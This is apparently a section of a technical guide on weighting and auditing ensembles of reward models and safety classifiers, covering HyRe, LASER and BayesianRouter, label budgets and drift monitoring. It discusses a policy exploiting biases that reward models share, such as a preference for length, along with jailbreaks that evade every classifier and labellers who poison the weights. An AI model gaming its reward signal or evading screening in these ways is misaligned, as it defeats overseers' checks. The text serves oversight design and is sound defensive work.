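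The calculation fails if the reviewer is no better than the members, which can happen when a request is in a language the reviewer does not read or a technical field they do not know. Review also cannot fully replace the other rules. A user in a live conversation needs some response before the reviewer has finished, and holding the message has the same immediate effect as blocking it. During reinforcement learning there are far too many responses to review, so operators can instead discard a disputed response or give it a cautious score.

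### Matching the rule to the use

Pooled weights are a reasonable default when some members are clearly stronger than others across many kinds of input. If the members are about equally good, or the labels come from a policy that no longer applies, uniform weights are simpler and lose little. Before using uniform weights, operators should remove near-copies of members or count each group of copies as one member.

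If the ensemble has to work acceptably for every group of users, weights based on the average record are unsuitable. Minimum weights are a rough alternative that operators can calculate from a table of accuracies. If the main concern is a change in the proportion of harmful prompts, the Robust Satisficing Ensemble addresses it more directly, but it requires every member to output probabilities and the labelled set to have enough examples of each label.

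Training a language model on reward scores requires more caution, because training pushes the model toward responses that the members overrate. A disagreement penalty or a mild tilt is a better starting point than the lowest score. The lowest score did worse than the mean in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, and using it requires the members' scores to share a common scale. The operators also need members with different early training and a limit on how far the language model can move from its initial state. For choosing among a handful of responses, the mean is usually enough.

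For safety screening, the most cautious score suits narrow categories where a single miss could be disastrous, such as help with building weapons. Using it for all traffic would block too many harmless requests. Uniform or pooled weights are suitable for a disputed prompt about ordinary coding, and would let it through. If a disputed prompt is about attacking a power station, blocking it until a person has reviewed it is justified.

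## Checking the weights with new labels

Every weighting rule described so far, local or fallback, relies on assumptions about unchecked inputs. Operators can replace some of those assumptions with a measurement by having people carefully label a random sample of those inputs.

### What a random sample measures

Suppose the operators draw prompts uniformly at random from last month's coding traffic and score each one +1, −1 or 0, as in the error bound. The average score estimates B's lead across all of that month's coding prompts. This estimate needs no smoothness bound, distance measure or overlap condition, because the labelled prompts come from the population the operators want to know about.

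The result holds only on average and only for that population. It does not cover next month's prompts or prompts that another filter removed before they were logged.

The number of labels depends on how often exactly one member is right. If that share is q and the gap is g, a 95% interval excludes zero once

n > 1.96² × (q − g²)/g²

The table uses the running example's rate of 28%.

| True gap | Labels needed if the observed gap equals the true one | Labels for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
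|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.10 | 104 | 212 |
| 0.05 | 427 | 872 |

The label counts in the middle column are minimums. About half of all samples show a gap smaller than the true one, so an operator who plans for 24 labels has only an even chance of a clear result. The normal approximation is also poor with so few labels. Exactly one member would be right on about seven of the 24 prompts, and an exact sign test on a 6 to 1 split gives a p-value of 0.125. An 8 to 1 split, which would take about 32 labels, gives 0.039.

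If labellers mislabel 5% of prompts at random, a true gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.18 on average. Mistakes that labellers share with one member are worse, because they raise that member's score.

### Labels collected at disagreements or alarms

Operators often label the prompts that look most informative, such as those where the members disagree. This works well for estimating the gap in accuracy between two safety classifiers, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong, and the prompt adds nothing to the gap. Operators can count disagreements without labels, so they can establish a gap of 0.05 with about 120 labelled disagreements, compared with about 430 random prompts.

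However, the raw results on disagreements overstate the gap in competence. In the example, B was right on 12 of the 14 disagreements (86%) and A on the other 2 (14%), although their competences on all 50 neighbours were 90% and 70%. To recover the gap, the operators multiply the difference on disagreements by the disagreement rate: 0.28 × (0.857 − 0.143) = 0.20. They cannot recover each member's competence this way, which log-odds weights require, because it also depends on how often both members are wrong together.

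Alarms create a similar problem. With the novelty threshold from the earlier example, 575 of every 10,000 prompts trigger an alarm. Suppose the operators label all 575 and a random 575 of the other 9,425. Suppose also that the system is right on 60% of the flagged prompts and 86% of the rest. A plain average of the labels gives an accuracy of 73%, but the true accuracy over all 10,000 prompts is 84.5%.

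The correction divides each result by the prompt's probability of selection. A flagged prompt had a probability of 1 and counts once, while each of the others had a probability of 575/9,425 and counts 16.4 times. The uneven weights reduce the effective sample size from 1,150 to about 645. Operators have to record these probabilities when they select the prompts. Every prompt also needs some chance of selection, because no correction can estimate how the system does on unflagged prompts if operators label only flagged ones.

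### HyRe: setting weights from a few labels

New labels can also set the weights. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduced HyRe, a method for adapting an ensemble to a new group of users or inputs. Its reward ensemble has 100 heads on top of one language model, similar to those in Qiao and colleagues' BayesianPRM.

The heads start with uniform weights. After people label a few examples from the target group, the weight of head k becomes

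w_k = exp(−E_k) / Σ exp(−E_j)

where E_k is the number of those examples it got wrong. Every mistake multiplies a head's weight by 0.37 before rescaling.

In the running example, B makes on average one fewer mistake than A for every five coding prompts. HyRe's rule gives B 73% of the weight when it has made one fewer mistake than A, 88% when it has made two fewer, and more than 99.99% when it has made ten fewer, as it would over the 50 neighbours. HyRe therefore moves from averaging the members towards picking one as labels accumulate, whereas log-odds weights with the same competences keep B at 72%.

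Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on RewardBench, a set of human-checked comparisons, with reward models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They set separate weights for each RewardBench subset.

| Accuracy on RewardBench, % | 2 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Ensemble, uniform weights | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, 1 label per subset | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, 5 labels per subset | 88.5 | 94.7 |
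| HyRe, 10 labels per subset | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best weights in hindsight | 93.1 | 97.2 |

With one label per subset, the smaller ensemble did worse than with uniform weights. With ten, it scored 2.6 points higher than with uniform weights but only 1.3 higher than the original model, and on difficult chat questions it still scored lower than the original, at 74.7% against 77.2%. Ten labels per subset is about 200 in total, and the operator also has to know which subset each new input belongs to.

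Counting the heads' mistakes worked better than using the probabilities they assigned. On a set of requests that a model should refuse, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with mistake counts and to 62.3% with probabilities. A probability-based loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake or one wrong label can remove almost all of a head's weight.

The labels can come from a random sample or from the prompts on which the heads are most uncertain. With 40 labels, choosing uncertain prompts gave 89.8% and random choice gave 88.8%. With a single label, random choice did better by about one percentage point. Labels chosen for uncertainty can update the weights, but they are a biased sample for measuring accuracy.

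#### Where reweighting stops helping

HyRe can only choose among behaviours that the heads already have. Lee and colleagues tried it on five data sets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. It raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2% on tissue images from a new hospital but did not improve on uniform weights on the other four, which included online comments labelled for toxicity. They suspect that reweighting helps much more when people disagree about which answer is better than when the inputs are of a new kind. If so, an operator facing an unfamiliar subject may gain little from reweighting.

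Anyone who supplies labels can influence the weights, so a group of users could push the ensemble towards accepting harmful material. Because the weights and the examples used to compute them are explicit, it is practical to log and review both.

Later work points to another limit, the correlation between members' scores. Wang and colleagues, whose fitted weights for four language models became extreme, also start from equal weights and adjust them on a small set of trusted results. They analyse a model in which all members are equally good and their scores follow bell curves. If each member alone is right 84% of the time, five independent members could reach 99%. With a correlation of 0.4 between their scores, five members reach 92%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above about 94%.

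### Choosing reward models during training

A language model in training produces responses much faster than people can label them. Two methods therefore try to use the training process to learn which reward model to trust. Both train the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of its own responses, and a reward model decides which response in each pair is better.

#### LASER

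Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each reward model is an arm, and the system sees a payoff only for the arm it pulls. For each batch of 16 prompts, an algorithm called LinUCB picks the reward model with the highest value of

predicted payoff for this batch + bonus for uncertainty

The prediction is a linear function of the prompts' average embedding. The bonus makes the system try reward models it has rarely used on similar batches. After the policy trains on the batch, the payoff is the negative of its training loss, so a low loss counts as a success.

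With four reward models and Llama-3-8B as the policy, LASER averaged 76.3% on three reasoning tests. Averaging the four reward models' scores gave 73.7%, and using only the top-ranked model on the leaderboard gave 74.9%. On open-ended requests, an AI judge preferred LASER's responses to those of the averaged ensemble 73% of the time, and to those of the top-ranked model 56% of the time. LASER learned to use one reward model for about half of the mathematics requests and to use others more often for creative writing, in line with their scores on labelled data.

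#### BayesianRouter

Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. Their BayesianRouter, presented at ICLR 2026, chooses a reward model separately for each pair of responses and starts with knowledge from human labels.

The offline stage is the router that beat every individual reward model on familiar data, but only narrowly on RewardBench 2. It encodes the prompt with both responses and learns a vector for each reward model. Training focuses on pairs that one reward model judged correctly and another did not. A second output predicts whether each model is right, so training can also use pairs that all the models judged correctly or all judged incorrectly.

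In the online stage, each reward model has a bell-shaped distribution over its vector, initially centred on the offline result. For each new pair, Thompson sampling draws one vector per model from these distributions and picks the model with the highest score. A model with an uncertain record sometimes gets a high score this way and is chosen. The training loss then updates only the chosen model's distribution.

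The table compares the full system with its parts. The first column gives the win rate against the policy before DPO training, with GPT-4 as judge, and the second gives accuracy on school mathematics. For the last column, Wu and Lu replayed 2,939 human-labelled pairs as if the policy had just produced them and counted how often each method gave the right label.

| | AlpacaEval-2 wins, % | GSM8K, % | Agreement with human labels, % |
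|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of reward model | 58.39 | 73.46 | 84.48 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 74.22 | 85.64 |
| Best single reward model in each test | 61.86 | 74.53 | 87.65 |
| LASER | 60.50 | 74.00 | 85.54 |
| Online stage only | 60.99 | 74.37 | 85.68 |
| Offline stage only | 61.61 | 74.68 | 87.92 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 75.66 | 88.23 |

The full system came first in every column, though by small margins. It beat the best single model by about 11 of 805 prompts on AlpacaEval-2 and 15 of 1,319 questions on GSM8K. LASER did worse than the best single model here, but not in Nguyen and colleagues' own tests, which used different reward models and a different policy.

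Most of the agreement with human labels came from the offline stage. Online feedback alone was 1.2 points better than random choice and 2 points worse than always using the best model. Adding it to the offline stage corrected a net nine of the 2,939 pairs. The replay may understate the value of online feedback, since the responses did not change as the policy learned. In actual training, the online stage added 1.6 points on AlpacaEval-2 and 1.0 on GSM8K.

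### What the online feedback measures

In both methods the feedback is the policy's own loss. For one pair, the DPO loss is

ln(1 + exp(−β × margin))

where the margin is how far the policy has shifted, since its starting point, towards the response that the reward model chose. Suppose the policy has shifted by 1 towards the longer of two answers, and β is 1. A reward model that picks the longer answer produces a loss of 0.31, and one that picks the shorter answer produces a loss of 1.31. The formula is the same whichever answer a person would prefer.

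The feedback can therefore reinforce an error that the policy and several reward models share. If two of four reward models overrate length, the policy learns to write longer answers. Those two models' choices then produce lower losses, so the router uses them more often and the answers get even longer. A reward model that correctly prefers the shorter answer produces higher losses, so the router uses it less.

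One reasonable argument for this signal is that a reward model with a strange bias can keep its loss low only on a narrow range of responses, and trying the other models moves the policy out of that range. Another is that contradictory labels are harder to learn than consistent ones, so a high loss can reveal a noisy reward model. When Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to the scores, LASER lost 0.55 points of accuracy, while using the reward models in a fixed order lost 1.6. On RewardBench, the reward models that a trained LASER bandit selected agreed with human choices more often than any single model did. But neither argument covers a consistent error that most models in the pool share.

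Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LASER needs at least one reward model that tracks human judgement on each input. They also warn that the bandit may favour a reward model built from the same language model as the policy, because language models tend to rate their own writing more highly.

More accurate feedback can train a worse policy. When Nguyen and colleagues based the payoff on whether the chosen answer was really correct and the rejected one wrong, average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.9%. One possible reason is that this payoff is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, which leaves the bandit with little to learn from.

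An ensemble that runs every member can use a better signal than either method's default. Wu and Lu tested a payoff that compares the selected model's loss with the average loss of all the reward models on the same pair. This removes the effect of pair difficulty, and it raised the online stage's agreement with human labels from 85.7% to 87.7%. The payoff still depends on the policy's loss, so only human labels on a random sample of the training pairs can reveal a shared error.

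### An order for the audit

Operators should finalize the weights before drawing the audit sample. They cannot test the weights on labels used to set them, including the few used for HyRe.

The audit should begin by comparing the system's final verdicts under local, pooled and uniform weights. Two weightings can differ in accuracy only on prompts where their verdicts differ, and such prompts may be rare. Suppose local and pooled weights give different verdicts on 5% of prompts, and local weights are right on 60% of those. Local weights then raise accuracy by 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.40), or one percentage point. Detecting that gain takes about 1,900 labels on randomly chosen prompts, or about 93 if the operators label only prompts where the two verdicts differ. If the gain is too small to detect with the labels the operators can collect, ease of maintenance favors pooled weights.

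It also helps to test a version of the method that ignores the input. Nguyen and colleagues replaced LinUCB with a bandit that does not look at the prompts, and average accuracy on the reasoning tests was 76.4%, compared with 76.3% for LinUCB. On those tests, the gain came from learning which reward models were useful in general. Without this comparison, an operator could have credited the gain to matching reward models with prompts.

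The next step is to measure accuracy by group and report the worst group's accuracy beside the average. A random sample is inefficient for this, since 1,000 prompts contain only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of traffic. Measuring a group accuracy near 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 labels. Operators can label that many prompts from each group, then weight each group's accuracy by its share of traffic to get the overall figure. The lowest of many measured accuracies is partly due to chance, so the worst group is worth sampling again before anyone changes the competence weights because of it.

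#### Tracking drift

Some drift can be detected without labels by tracking the share of each kind of prompt, the rate at which members disagree, the number of novelty alarms and the average weight of each member. But all of these can stay steady while competence falls, for example when attackers find a wording that every member misses.

A small weekly sample of new labels can detect a broad drop in accuracy. Suppose the system is normally right on 90% of prompts. Each week, the operators label 100 random prompts and investigate if the system got fewer than 84 right. They would have about one false alarm a year. If accuracy dropped to 80%, they would have about an 80% chance of noticing in the first week. A drop confined to 1% of prompts would almost never show up in this sample, so high-risk groups need their own samples.

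Operators should collect new labels immediately after some events. After a round of policy training, they should sample and label responses from the new policy, including those selected by best-of-n if the system uses it. When a new jailbreak starts to circulate, they should label examples of it and check the members' verdicts on rewordings. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a similar change among developers, from training a reward model once to retraining it as the policy develops.

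### What a passed audit leaves untested

An audit cannot rule out rare failures. If 1,000 random prompts contain no dangerous misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or up to about 3,000 misses a day in a system that handles a million prompts daily.

The labels can also be wrong. Reviewers may miss a subtle flaw in a piece of code or prefer a confident but wrong answer, and members trained on similar judgements will tend to make the same mistakes. An audit based on these labels would count those mistakes as correct. Having specialists relabel part of the sample shows how often this happens in their fields.

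A reward model's accuracy on pairs is also only an indirect measure of what training will produce. *Preference learning in shades of gray* points out that a reward model can agree with human preferences on familiar data and still lead to a poorly aligned policy. Operators who train on the scores therefore need people to judge both the ensemble's verdicts and the trained model's responses.
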